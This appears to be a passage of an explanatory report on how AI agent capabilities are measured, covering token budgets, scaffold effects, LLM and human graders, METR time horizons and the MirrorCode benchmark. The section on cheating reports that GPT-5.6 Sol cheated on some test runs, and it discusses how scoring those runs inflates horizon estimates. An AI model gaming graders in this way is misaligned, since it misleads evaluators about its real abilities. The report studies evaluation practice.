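AISI also gives a rule of thumb that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week-long task billions. This is a steeper increase than the fitted exponents imply, so it can only be a loose guide. The fit also excludes tasks that no agent solved. If agents failed some of these because they had too few tokens, the true relationship may be steeper than the fitted one.

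To see what a fixed budget does, suppose a one-hour task takes 2 million tokens and the exponent is 1. An older model can do tasks of up to four hours, and a newer model can do all six tasks in the suite if it has enough tokens.

| Task length | Tokens needed | Older model, either budget | Newer model, 10 million | Newer model, 40 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 2 million | Pass | Pass | Pass |
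| 2 hours | 4 million | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 4 hours | 8 million | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 8 hours | 16 million | Fail | Out of tokens | Pass |
| 16 hours | 32 million | Fail | Out of tokens | Pass |
| 32 hours | 64 million | Fail | Out of tokens | Out of tokens |

With 10 million tokens per task, the models tie at three out of six, and the evaluator sees no progress. With 40 million, the newer model leads five to three, and even that understates the progress. If the exponent were 0.7, 10 million tokens would be enough for tasks of about ten hours instead of five, so the newer model would pass one more task but still run out of tokens on the longest two. With the larger budget, failures also use more tokens than successes. If the older model uses all 40 million tokens on each task it fails, it uses 134 million on the suite, while the newer model uses 102 million.

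AISI found much the same in its own results. When it raised the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the leading models' 80 percent time horizon on its cybersecurity tasks rose from about 2 hours to 14. Time horizons also grew about 60 percent faster across models from the past year at the larger budget, which would shorten a doubling time of four months, for example, to two and a half. No model could complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens. One model used up to a billion tokens on Epoch's MirrorCode.

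AISI kept its limit of 2.5 million tokens in some work because, without it, models solved so many of the tasks that AISI could not calculate a time horizon. A tight limit can thus keep an easy test useful for comparing models. But the result then shows what a model can do within the limit, and readers may mistake this for the most it can do.

Some evidence goes against AISI's link between human time and tokens. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) finds that, on 500 SWE-bench tasks, experts' difficulty ratings only weakly predict how many tokens an agent uses. It also finds that using more tokens doesn't reliably lead to more success, partly because some agents that use many tokens keep viewing and editing the same files. The two results can both be true, because most SWE-bench tasks are fairly short, while AISI's range from very short to many hours, and a trend is easier to see over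 a wider range. AISI also counts only the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each task, which leaves out most of the wasted effort. Its result is better suited to choosing a token budget for a whole suite than to predicting how many tokens one task will take.

### When the scaffold changes the result

GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 depended heavily on the software connecting it to the test. ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and requires it to write down anything it will need later. Astra's best score on this harness was 62.7 percent, at a cost of $26,098. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. With it, Astra scored 99.9 percent for $18,817, and 96.7 percent even with its reasoning effort set to "none".

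An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had shown the same effect. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how retaining the model's reasoning and condensing its conversations tripled its scores. People have since compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, but The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that these scores come from different harnesses. The fair comparison is between Sol's 7.8 percent and Astra's 62.7 percent, which is still a very large improvement.

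METR found nothing like this on its own tasks. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares METR's general-purpose scaffolds with the specialised ones that Anthropic and OpenAI make for programmers. METR recalculated the time horizons on many random resamples of the data. With Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's Claude Code beat METR's scaffold in 50.7 percent of the resamples, about what one would expect if there were no difference. With GPT-5, OpenAI's Codex did better than METR's scaffold in only 14.5 percent, so it may have been slightly worse, but the difference was not statistically significant. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens hardly changed its result.

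This test covered only two models, but *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* also reports small differences between scaffolds, with the same model's success rate on coding tasks varying by 0 to 8 percentage points. This is probably because all of these scaffolds let the model read and change files and run programs, and the files preserve most of its progress. In ARC-AGI-3, a model on the Standard harness loses any earlier reasoning it hasn't written down. A scaffold probably matters most when it lacks something the task requires, and much less when it refines a setup that already works.

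Scaffolds with similar success rates can have very different costs. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* finds up to 40-fold differences in the number of tokens used per solved task. This only makes the evaluation more expensive if the budget is generous, but if it is tight, the less efficient scaffold uses up its budget first, and the evaluator may mistake the scaffold's inefficiency for a weakness of the model.

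### Expensive now, cheap later

Few people will use a model for something that takes $20,000 worth of computing, but it is still worth testing whether the model can do it, because the price may soon fall. In *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, the researcher Ben Cottier reports that the price of reaching a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the benchmark and the level. At those rates, something that costs $18,000 today would cost between $20 and $2,000 a year from now. Cottier estimates that thorough testing may cost millions of dollars a year, but without it, people may not learn of a capability until it is already cheap.

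An evaluator also has to pay for every task and every failed attempt, while a user may need only one success. So users may be able to afford a capability long before evaluators can afford to measure it.

Cottier cautions that prices may not keep falling this fast. Also, his examples are about answering questions, such as matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science, and the price of long agent tasks may fall more slowly. But even if a price fell at a tenth of the slow rate, measured on a logarithmic scale, it would drop by about a fifth in a year.

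AISI is trying to reduce the need for large budgets by predicting their results from cheaper runs, though testing those predictions still requires enough expensive runs. It is also looking for the smallest informative budget by checking when extra tokens stop helping a model solve harder tasks.

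## Why is work without a checkable answer so seldom measured?

A larger token budget gives a model more chances to succeed, but the evaluator still has to find out whether it did. A program can check a bug fix in seconds, but not whether a memo gives a company good advice. A specialist may need hours to judge the memo and may still disagree with a colleague.

The memo is a fuzzy task, one whose goal is unclear or whose success is hard to check. Long projects often have both problems, so the shortage of fuzzy tasks is probably worst among the longest tasks in a test suite.

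### How scores come to favour checkable work

Benchmark builders leave out tasks without a checkable answer because they want to run the same tasks on every new model without hiring graders each time. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes the statement in METR's original paper on time horizons that all the tasks can be scored automatically, which restricts the format of solutions and tends to reduce open-endedness and the need for value judgments. Adding harder tasks that can be scored automatically doesn't solve this problem, which is why the newsletter Understanding AI treats it as a deeper challenge than the shortage of hard tasks.

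Developers can improve models fastest on the tasks that evaluators find easiest to measure, because tasks that are easy to grade are also easy to train on. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training strengthens whatever led to a high score. A program that checks answers can supply a huge number of scores cheaply. Newsroom America reports that this method has driven gains in coding and mathematics but is harder to apply where nobody can quickly confirm success.

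A clear success signal also helps the model during the test. Adamczewski said on Epoch AI's podcast that a model can track its progress fairly well on precisely specified tasks like those in MirrorCode. It can keep working for many times the length of its context window, the amount of text it can process at once. A model writing a strategy memo gets no such signal, so it may stop too early or spoil a good draft.

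A small example shows how this affects scores. Suppose half the work in some job is checkable and a model succeeds at 80 percent of it, but at only 30 percent of the fuzzy half. Its success rate on the whole job is 55 percent. A benchmark in which 95 percent of the tasks are checkable would give it 77.5 percent. In general,

overstatement = (*B* − *W*) × (*C* − *F*)

where *B* and *W* are the checkable shares of the benchmark and of the real work, and *C* and *F* are the model's success rates on checkable and fuzzy tasks. The benchmark can exaggerate progress as well. If the model had succeeded at 40 percent of checkable tasks and 20 percent of fuzzy ones a year earlier, it would have gained 25 points on the job and 38.5 on the benchmark.

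A lopsided sample doesn't prove that scores are too high, because models might do equally well on work with and without checkable answers. There is little evidence on whether they do, because so few people measure the second kind. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, but warns that progress on work that is harder to verify may not have sped up as much. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also said that its index covers easily verified tasks and might exaggerate the real improvement.

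Those are warnings about what the measures leave out, not measurements of fuzzy work. One Useful Thing's *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)* (2026) says that in 30 months AI went from terrible to superhuman at solving math problems but remained quite a bad long-form writer. This fits the theory, but it is one commentator's impression.

Other things besides checkability also make work easy for a model. In OpenAI's figures for its own research work, agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks in monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of tasks in writing code for the systems that run finished models. Programs can test much of that code, while monitoring a training run seems to call for more judgment. The tasks may differ in length, so the comparison doesn't refute the theory, but it does show that checkability alone isn't enough to predict success rates.

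### Programs, models and people as graders

An evaluator's choice of grader largely determines what kinds of work the evaluation can include.

| Grader | Cost of grading one more attempt | Would a second grading agree? | Work it can cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Usually close to zero | Nearly always | Work whose correct result someone can specify in advance |
| LLM judge with a rubric | Cents to tens of dollars | Usually with the same judge, less often with another | Work where experts can list what a good result contains |
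| People | Minutes to hours of specialist time | Often not | Anything an expert can assess |

Programs grade work cheaply and consistently, but even in software they check only part of what matters. METR's *Notes* describe a March 2026 study in which software project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written repairs that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. The tests check how the repaired program behaves, but a maintainer may reject a working repair because it is hard to read or doesn't fit the rest of the project. METR suggests that agents might do better with more elicitation or human feedback, so the result doesn't show that the rejected repairs couldn't have been fixed.

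APEX-Agents, which the company Mercor released in January 2026, uses an LLM judge, a language model that grades the outputs. Its 480 tasks cover investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. An agent receives the files and office software of a simulated project and must produce something like a valuation or a legal analysis. Professionals wrote a rubric, or list of criteria, for each task, and the judge checks each one. An output passes only if it meets all the criteria. The best agent at release, which used Google's Gemini 3 Flash, passed 24 percent of the tasks on its first attempt.

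This all-or-nothing rule gives low scores even to agents that do most of the work correctly. If each rubric had four independent points, an agent that met each point 70 percent of the time would pass only 24 percent of the tasks (0.7⁴). The rule also compounds the judge's mistakes. A judge that is right about 98 percent of individual points would wrongly fail a perfect output 8 percent of the time (1 − 0.98⁴).

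OpenAI's GDPval relies on professionals to supply its tasks and grade the results. They contributed tasks from their own work, which took about seven hours on average, along with the documents they had produced. Other professionals in the same occupation compare a model's document with the human one, without knowing which is which, and pick the better one or call it a tie. When OpenAI released the benchmark in September 2025, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6 percent of the comparisons. In December, OpenAI reported 70.9 percent for its own GPT-5.2. Each comparison takes an expert more than an hour, so seven comparisons take at least as much expert time as doing an average task once.

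The Remote Labor Index covers work that is even harder for a program to grade. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI released it in October 2025. It has 240 freelance projects, including animations, architectural designs and video games, which took the freelancers about 29 hours each on average. Evaluators compare an agent's files with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work. The best agent at release succeeded on six projects, or 2.5 percent.

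The best scores on these two human-graded tests, released a month apart, were 47.6 percent on GDPval and 2.5 percent on the freelance projects. The results are compatible because GDPval has shorter tasks that mostly call for ordinary office documents, while many of the freelance projects require an agent to produce and inspect images, sound or 3D models. Neither score applies to office work or remote work in general, and both describe models from 2025, which newer models have far surpassed.

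People can even grade original research, though only in small amounts. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a study in which agents had six days to answer the research questions of two unpublished papers. The researchers who wrote those papers had spent months on the same questions. They reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. They knew an AI system had written them, and they may have preferred their own approach. Blind review would remove the first bias, but anyone who knows the question well enough to grade the work probably has a favourite way of answering it.

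### How much human grading an LLM judge can replace

Human grading is so expensive that evaluators would like a model to do most of it. GDPval describes an automated grader that agreed with human experts 66 percent of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71 percent. The two figures are close partly because the experts are inconsistent. If every comparison had two possible verdicts, one of them right, and graders erred independently, an expert would be right about 82 percent of the time and the automated grader about 75 percent.

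Evaluators can correct for a judge's bias by having it grade every output, having people regrade a random sample, and adjusting the judge's overall score by the difference. If the judge passes 80 percent of all outputs, but on the sample it passes 7 percentage points more than people do, the corrected score is 73 percent. The correction becomes more precise as people regrade more outputs.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that a judge model no more accurate than the model it grades can reduce the number of human labels needed by at most about half. An evaluator who would have needed 1,000 human labels to reach a given precision still needs at least about 500.

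A simple case shows where the limit comes from. Suppose the judge can grade as many outputs as the evaluator likes at no cost, and the evaluator combines its verdicts with the human ones in the best possible way. Then

human labels needed = labels needed without a judge × (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. Suppose also that the judge and the model each answer 90 percent of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, and that the judge marks the model's answer as right whenever it matches its own. The saving then depends on how often both are wrong about the same question.

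| Overlap between the judge's mistakes and the model's | Human labels saved |
|---|---|
| None | 44% |
| As much as chance would produce | 39% |
| Half of the model's mistakes | 20% |
| All of the model's mistakes | 0% |

A judge that shares all of the model's mistakes approves every answer, so its verdicts contain no information. In this example, the saving approaches half only if the judge and the model are both nearly perfect and are never wrong about the same question. By contrast, a judge with 99 percent accuracy and independent errors would save about 90 percent of the labels.

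*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) cites research in which LLM judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. It also cites a finding that replacing the judge can change a benchmark score even when the answers stay the same. Using several judges helps less if they all learned from similar data and make similar errors.

The limit matters most for the newest models, because an evaluator testing the best model available has no better one to use as a judge. But the theorem assumes that the judge is no better at grading answers than the model is at producing them, and this may be false. Recognising a good answer is often easier than writing one, and a rubric gives the judge information that the model doesn't have. A judge with a good rubric could therefore reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. Experts have to spend time writing the rubric,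 but this is worthwhile if the test will be used on many models.

The theorem also assumes that the human labels are correct. This assumption is reasonable for a mathematics question with a known answer, but much less so for work that experts disagree about almost a third of the time.

### When the grader can't see the difference

Mahran makes a more general argument about the limits of graders, human or AI. He describes a grader by the differences it can perceive. If two cases *s* and *s′* look identical to the grader, then anything it computes from what it perceives must also be identical:

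if *P*(*s*) = *P*(*s′*), then verdict(*s*) = verdict(*s′*)

Here *P* is the grader's perception, which divides all possible cases into groups whose members the grader can't tell apart. The grader can therefore certify only distinctions it can perceive.

Two legal memos can cite the same cases and reach the same conclusion even though a court would accept the argument in only one of them. A grader that can check citations but can't tell the two arguments apart will give both memos the same verdict, and will be wrong about one of them. Grading more memos or giving the model harder cases won't fix this, because neither makes the grader better at judging arguments.

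A second grader helps if it can distinguish cases that look the same to the first. One that understands court procedure would help with the memos, but one that is only better at checking citations would not. A diverse group of graders can therefore distinguish more cases than its best member can. But the evaluator can't tell from the grades when the group is still inadequate, because a pass from a grader that missed a flaw looks the same as a pass from one that would have caught it.

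This argument is theoretical and idealises how judges work. A real LLM judge may notice a flaw in some attempts and overlook it in others, so repeated grading can help more than the argument implies. The argument is most useful for checking claims about judges. A judge's high agreement with people on ordinary outputs doesn't show that it can tell excellent work from work that only looks excellent, unless the sample contains enough of both and the people can tell them apart.

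### Taking tasks from finished work

One proposal for measuring fuzzier work is to collect tasks from engineers as they do their normal jobs. Before starting a task, an engineer saves a copy of the code and writes a few lines about what she wants to achieve. After she finishes, a language model expands those lines into instructions for an agent and drafts a rubric for an LLM judge. The engineer checks both. An agent then attempts the task from the saved copy, and the judge or the engineer grades the result.

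The engineer is a good grader because she has just solved the same problem. She can judge whether she would accept the agent's version in place of her own, and the proposal assumes this takes her less than 5 percent of the time she spent making the task. Her work can also serve as the human baseline at little extra cost, because her employer needed it anyway.

The proposal is to keep the total cost of grading a task, over its useful life, close to the cost of one baseline. If one grading costs 5 percent as much as a baseline, 20 gradings cost as much as the baseline. At $310 an hour, the rate used earlier for long baselines, a baseline for a 32-hour task costs $9,920. Each grading would then take 1.6 hours and cost $496.

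If the evaluator needs to measure consistency, twenty gradings cover only three models on one task, at METR's usual six attempts per task. But many attempts fail so obviously that they take little time to grade. If half of the attempts were like this and took a tenth as long to grade, the same money would pay for about 36 gradings, enough for six models.

The 5 percent figure may also be optimistic. On GDPval, where the grader is a different expert from the one who did the work, grading takes at least 14 percent as long as the task. An engineer who grades an agent's work the next day has an advantage over that expert, but she will lose some of that advantage by the time the next model comes out in a few months. The proposal works best if the rubric captures enough of what she knows for an LLM judge to take over the grading.

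Some work is too fuzzy even for this. Someone who writes a strategy document may not be able to say what would have made a different one equally good. Evaluators can still test some of the skills involved by giving an agent a larger project with a checkable outcome. To reach an ambitious research goal, for example, an agent must set priorities and manage its resources, even if a program can verify the result. Success shows that the agent did these things well enough for that project, but failure doesn't show which skill it lacked.

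### Scoring philosophical arguments

In its November 2026 update, METR tested models on scoring philosophical arguments, a task whose answers are hard to check. According to Newsroom America, the models performed worse than humans. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed METR's move towards more creative evaluations and said he was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks.

A test of judging philosophical arguments is harder to interpret than a mathematics exam because it has no answer key. Evaluators usually have to compare a model's scores with those of people who are good at judging arguments. A model may do poorly because it misses a flaw that those people noticed, which is a lack of ability by any standard. It may also do poorly because it identifies the same flaws but weighs them differently, which could be the kind of disagreement that is ordinary among philosophers.

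Disagreement between experts also limits how closely any grader can match them. Under classical test theory, if two equally reliable experts' scores correlate at 0.5, even a grader who always knew an argument's true quality would correlate at only √0.5 ≈ 0.71 with either expert. A model's result therefore means little until the evaluator has compared it with how closely people agree with one another.

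The reported result gives the direction of the gap, but not how far behind models are or how fast they are catching up. If models are worse than people at telling good arguments from bad ones, evaluators have reason to be careful about using them to grade essays, policy advice or research proposals, whose quality depends largely on the argument.

The table orders different kinds of work roughly from easiest to hardest to check.

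| Kind of work | Best available check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with a numerical answer or a formal proof | A program | Whether the result is interesting |
| Software with an exact specification | A program that compares outputs | Whether people can maintain the code |
| Breaking into a test system | A program that looks for the hidden text | Whether defenders would have noticed the attack |
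| Repairs to an existing program | Hidden tests, followed by a maintainer's review | Problems that appear only after later changes |
| Financial, legal and consulting documents | An LLM judge with a rubric, or an expert comparison | Strengths and flaws that nobody thought to put in the rubric |
| Animation, design and video | People who compare the result with a professional's | Differences in taste between clients |
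| Original research | Reviewers who have worked on the same question | The value of an approach the reviewers dislike |
| Philosophical arguments | Comparison with people's scores | Whether those people are right |
| Choosing a research direction | The outcome, years later | What the rejected alternatives would have achieved |

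## What happens when models outgrow the longest tasks in a test suite?

A test suite stops measuring the best models once they can do its longest tasks, even if a program can grade every task. METR's time horizon is the best-documented example, because METR kept publishing results while fewer and fewer of its tasks were still hard for the best models.

The horizon is the task length at which METR's fitted curve gives a model a 50 percent chance of success. METR also publishes a shorter horizon for an 80 percent chance. When several tasks are variations on one problem, METR gives them less weight, so nine related tasks count as much as three unrelated ones.

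If the slope of the curve, β, is 1, the odds of success take a very simple form:

odds of success = *H* / *t*

Here *H* is the model's horizon and *t* is the length of the task. A model with an 8-hour horizon has 8 to 1 odds of succeeding at a one-hour task, a success rate of 89 percent. Its odds of succeeding at a 32-hour task are 1 to 4, or 20 percent.

### Why easy tasks stop helping

This formula also shows why many short tasks can't make up for a lack of long ones. Suppose a model passes 98 percent of tasks that take a person ten minutes. Its odds are 49 to 1, so its horizon should be 490 minutes, or about 8 hours. If it passes 99 percent, its odds are 99 to 1 and its horizon should be 16.5 hours. One extra failure in a hundred tasks halves the estimate, and a broken task can cause that failure as easily as a weakness in the model.

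A task that a model passes 98 percent of the time provides about a thirteenth as much information about its ability as one it passes half the time. In theory, 200 such tasks provide as much information as about 16 that the model passes half the time, but only if the assumed curve relating ability to the chance of passing has exactly the right shape and the easy tasks contain almost no errors.

The evaluator therefore has to rely on the longest tasks. Suppose only 5 of a suite's 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, and a model passes 3 of them. At the 95 percent confidence level, its true success rate on such tasks could be anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent. If β is 1, its horizon could be anywhere from 3 to 300 hours. If the model passes all 5, its success rate is probably above 55 percent, and so its horizon is probably more than 16 hours, but the evaluator can't set an upper limit.

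Running each of five tasks six times gives 30 results instead of five, but most of the extra results repeat what the evaluator already knows. Fithian found that in METR's data, 83 percent of sets of repeated runs were all passes or all failures. If the runs had been independent, the figure would have been about 60 percent.

More tasks would help. In the simple case with β at 1, an evaluator needs about 32 tasks close to the model's horizon to estimate that horizon within a factor of two in either direction. Even that assumes the evaluator knows exactly how long each task takes a person.

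### More tasks, and a different trend

METR expanded its suite in January 2026, partly to deal with this problem. The new version, called Time Horizon 1.1, added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly because the old versions were confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored. The estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 became more precise, with the upper end of its confidence interval falling from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate.

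The new tasks also changed the apparent speed of progress. On the old suite, the first version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 5.4 minutes and GPT-5 had one of 138 minutes. On the new suite, their horizons were 3.5 and 214 minutes. The two models came out 29 months apart, so the horizon doubled every 6.2 months on the old suite and every 4.9 months on the new one.

METR's own trend lines use many more models, but they also changed.

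| Period | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The top row is hardly a test of the new suite, because METR reused its earlier estimates for the oldest models instead of rerunning them. METR also switched evaluation software, but attributes most of the changes in the horizons to the new tasks and to chance. It thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, since it had no strict rule for choosing them. Adding tasks to keep up with models is therefore likely to change what a suite measures.

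### From 12 hours to "at least 16"

Within months, the next models reached the limit of what the expanded suite could measure. The table gives METR's January 2026 estimates for the first four models and its original estimates for two later ones.

| Model | 50 percent horizon | Confidence interval | Upper end divided by lower end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, first version | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | 4.3 |
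| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours | 4.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.0 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours | 3.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours | 13 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | no reliable upper limit | – |

METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was twice as long as the one for the previous leader, GPT-5.2, released two months earlier. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left METR with little basis for an upper limit on the estimate. He concludes that the apparent acceleration could be a statistical artefact. David Rein of METR stressed that the measurement is "extremely noisy".

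The interval from 5 to 66 hours spans 3.7 doublings. If horizons double every four months, that is about 15 months of progress, so the result was compatible with both a slowdown and a large jump.

Mythos Preview reached the limit of what the suite could measure. Faster, Please's *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* reports that people on social media took the result as a sign that AI was taking off, and that the model completed some tasks that would take people roughly 16 hours. A 50 percent horizon of that length is a stronger claim, because it means that the model succeeds on about half of all such tasks, including those that are hard for it. But the claim depends on the few tasks that long in the suite.

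### How cheating changes the estimate

With so few long tasks, how an evaluator scores cheating can affect the estimate more than anything else. METR's time-horizon estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated. The highest figure is more than 23 times the lowest.

An evaluator can count a run in which the model cheats as a failure, leave it out, or count it as a success. Each choice gives a higher estimate of the model's horizon than the one before. Suppose a model honestly passes two of five 16-hour tasks, cheats on two and fails one. With β at 1, its horizon is 10.7 hours if cheating counts as failure, 32 hours if those runs are left out, and 64 hours if cheating counts as success.

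A run in which the model cheated doesn't show whether it could have done the work honestly. Counting cheating as failure is the safest choice for someone who wants to know what a model can certainly do, but the resulting figure is a poor upper bound. Leaving the runs out works only if the model cheats about equally on tasks it could and couldn't do honestly. If it cheats mostly when it is stuck, the remaining tasks are too easy and the estimated horizon is too long. Counting cheating as success measures how well the model gets past the grader, which is useful to know for other reasons, but doesn't measure its ability to do the task.

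Improving graders and closing loopholes would remove most of this uncertainty for later models. Evaluators can also repair a task and rerun it on a model they have already tested, as long as the developer still offers access to that model.

### METR's November update

METR released a new version of its chart on 20 November 2026. The update by Kinniment and colleagues adds more open-ended tasks and some that should take people far longer than the old ones. Faisal (2026), relying on reporting by The Information, writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of tasks models can finish keeps doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

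Whether this is an acceleration depends on which earlier figure it is compared with. A doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is much shorter than the 196 days for 2019 to 2025, somewhat shorter than the 131 days since 2023, and longer than the 89 days since 2024. The figures come from different tasks and periods, so they don't show that progress has recently sped up or slowed down.

The new result fits the old ones. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 with a horizon of 3.6 hours, and Astra followed 13 months later. If Astra's horizon is 40 hours, it is 11 times as long as GPT-5's, so the horizon doubled every 3.7 months on average. But GPT-5's confidence interval runs from 2 to 8 hours, so even if the 40 hours were exact, the doubling time could be anywhere from about 3 to 5.6 months.

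They are not exact, partly because the lengths of the added tasks are estimates. Fithian counts 29 percent of the tasks in the earlier suite as having no valid human time, often because too few people succeeded. For those tasks, METR used an expert's figure instead.

If the time estimates for long tasks are consistently off by a factor of two, a steady trend can look like a slowdown or a speed-up. Suppose horizons appear to have grown from 1 hour to 16 hours in 14.4 months, which is four doublings, or one every 3.6 months. If the 16-hour tasks really take people only 8 hours, there were three doublings, one every 4.8 months. If they really take 32 hours, there were five, one every 2.9 months.

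Measured times can produce the same kind of error. ErnestScribbler, whose reanalysis otherwise found METR's doubling times robust, points out that more skilled people may have attempted the harder tasks. If so, the recorded times for hard tasks are too short relative to those for easy tasks, and progress has been faster than the chart suggests. ErnestScribbler could not test this and has asked METR for the data.

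*Think Fast* (2026), an outside study, measures the length of tasks that models can do without first writing out their reasoning. When the analysis was limited to tasks with measured rather than estimated human times, most models' horizons became shorter and the doubling time became longer. The estimated times may therefore have made progress look faster in that study. But few tasks were left, and the results were very noisy. The study also used a different collection of tasks from METR's, so it doesn't show that METR's estimates have the same bias.

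The work-week figure also applies mainly to tasks with checkable answers. On tasks that call for judgment, models still did worse than people.

### Rebuilding whole programs

MirrorCode, a benchmark Epoch AI developed with METR, gets past the 16-hour limit by using much larger tasks. The model has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its code. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* lists 25 target programs, including Unix utilities, interpreters, and tools for bioinformatics, cryptography and compression. The model's version must produce exactly the same output as the original on a set of tests, some of which the model never sees, so it can't pass by storing the expected outputs in a table. The model also works without internet access.

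The builders know that every task is possible, because the original program exists and the model has enough information to reproduce its behaviour. This is an advantage for week-long tasks, because when every model fails an ordinary one, the evaluator cannot be sure it was possible.

The best-known result concerns gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with over 40 commands and about 16,000 lines of code. Epoch believes an engineer without AI help would need 2 to 17 weeks to rebuild it. Claude Opus 4.7 did it in 14 hours for $251. At $100 an hour and 40 hours a week, the engineer would cost between $8,000 and $68,000.

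The best versions of gotree passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, failing one that involved a rarely used command for editing dates. Epoch regards this as nearly perfect, which seems fair, but these versions would fail under all-or-nothing grading.

Nobody has timed a person on gotree, so it is hard to place on METR's chart. The estimated range of 2 to 17 weeks, or 80 to 680 hours, covers about three doublings, which is about 11 months of progress at one doubling every 3.6 months. The result supports the claim that the model can do some tasks that take people weeks, but it can't show whether the model is ahead of METR's trend.

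Tasks like these also need large budgets. Epoch says many software benchmarks spend only $1 to $10 per attempt, even on tasks that would take a person weeks. One attempt at one of MirrorCode's largest programs cost $2,600 and ran for 19 days without human help. Epoch's leaderboard now allows 10 billion tokens and seven days per attempt, so a 19-day attempt would exceed the time limit. The leaderboard uses 15 programs, each in two programming languages, with three attempts at each task, for a total of 90 attempts. Testing a model would cost about $23,000 if every attempt cost as much as the one at gotree, or $234,000 if every attempt cost $2,600.

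Contamination is a more serious weakness. The target programs are open source, so models have probably seen the original code in training. Epoch screened the programs for signs that models had memorised them. Models rebuilt several programs that showed no such signs and failed to rebuild some that did. If memory explained most of the results, one would expect the opposite. Epoch therefore believes the ability would carry over to unfamiliar code, but it can't rule out that memory helped. A model may also benefit from having read code it can't recite, for instance by remembering how the program is organised, and a screen for memorised text could miss this. Epoch keeps the tasks for three programs private to protect against future training on the benchmark itself.

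Models could solve many of MirrorCode's early tasks before the benchmark came out, and the leaderboard now leaves out the ten smallest programs. The large programs still distinguish stronger models from weaker ones, and Epoch says the benchmark is not fully solved. Builders can add bigger programs, so they can probably keep MirrorCode hard for longer than a suite whose tasks they have to write by hand.

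A suite with longer tasks would still test only one kind of work. In MirrorCode, a model can check any detail by running the original program, and it never has to decide what the software should do. In October, agents doing OpenAI's own research work succeeded at only 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. In one setting a model can complete a job that would take a person several weeks, while in another it is unreliable at a job of a few hours, so human time may not be a good measure of difficulty.

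### What an hour means to a model

Human time is useful only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI systems. Fithian finds this is generally true of METR's software tasks, apart from the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes. It is less true elsewhere. Fithian cites METR's finding of little connection between human time and success on video-understanding tasks, and a later study that found a weak connection across a wide range of economically useful work.

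Fithian found the flat stretch by fitting a spline, a flexible curve that can bend to follow the data. Both of Fithian's models predicted success better than METR's curve on task families left out of the fitting. Most of the improvement came from AI systems from around the time of GPT-4, which had horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest systems, Fithian's curves were nearly the same as METR's, so the flat stretch does not explain why recent horizons are so uncertain.

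Fithian then estimated an ability score for each system directly from its passes and failures, without converting it into hours. After rescaling, these scores were almost identical to METR's published horizons. METR's chart therefore seems to be a good record of how ability on these tasks has grown, even where its labels in minutes and hours are misleading.

The labels may not work for longer tasks. METR's older suite went up to about 30 hours, and Fithian sees no reason to assume that difficulty keeps rising at the same rate beyond that. Tasks of 40 and 400 hours might be equally hard for AI systems, perhaps because a longer project mostly contains more of the same work. A slight improvement could then move a model's horizon from 40 to 400 hours. If difficulty instead rose steeply after 40 hours, because people had to coordinate many parts of a project, the horizon could stay the same while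 models improved a great deal.

The choice of curve also matters more beyond the tested range. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compares METR's logistic curve with an exponential one on Project Euler, a collection of mathematical programming puzzles. In the exponential curve, the chance of success falls with human time as it would if a model had the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of work. The two curves gave similar model rankings and horizons. The paper calls the logistic curve convenient but doesn't treat it as an explanation of how models fail.

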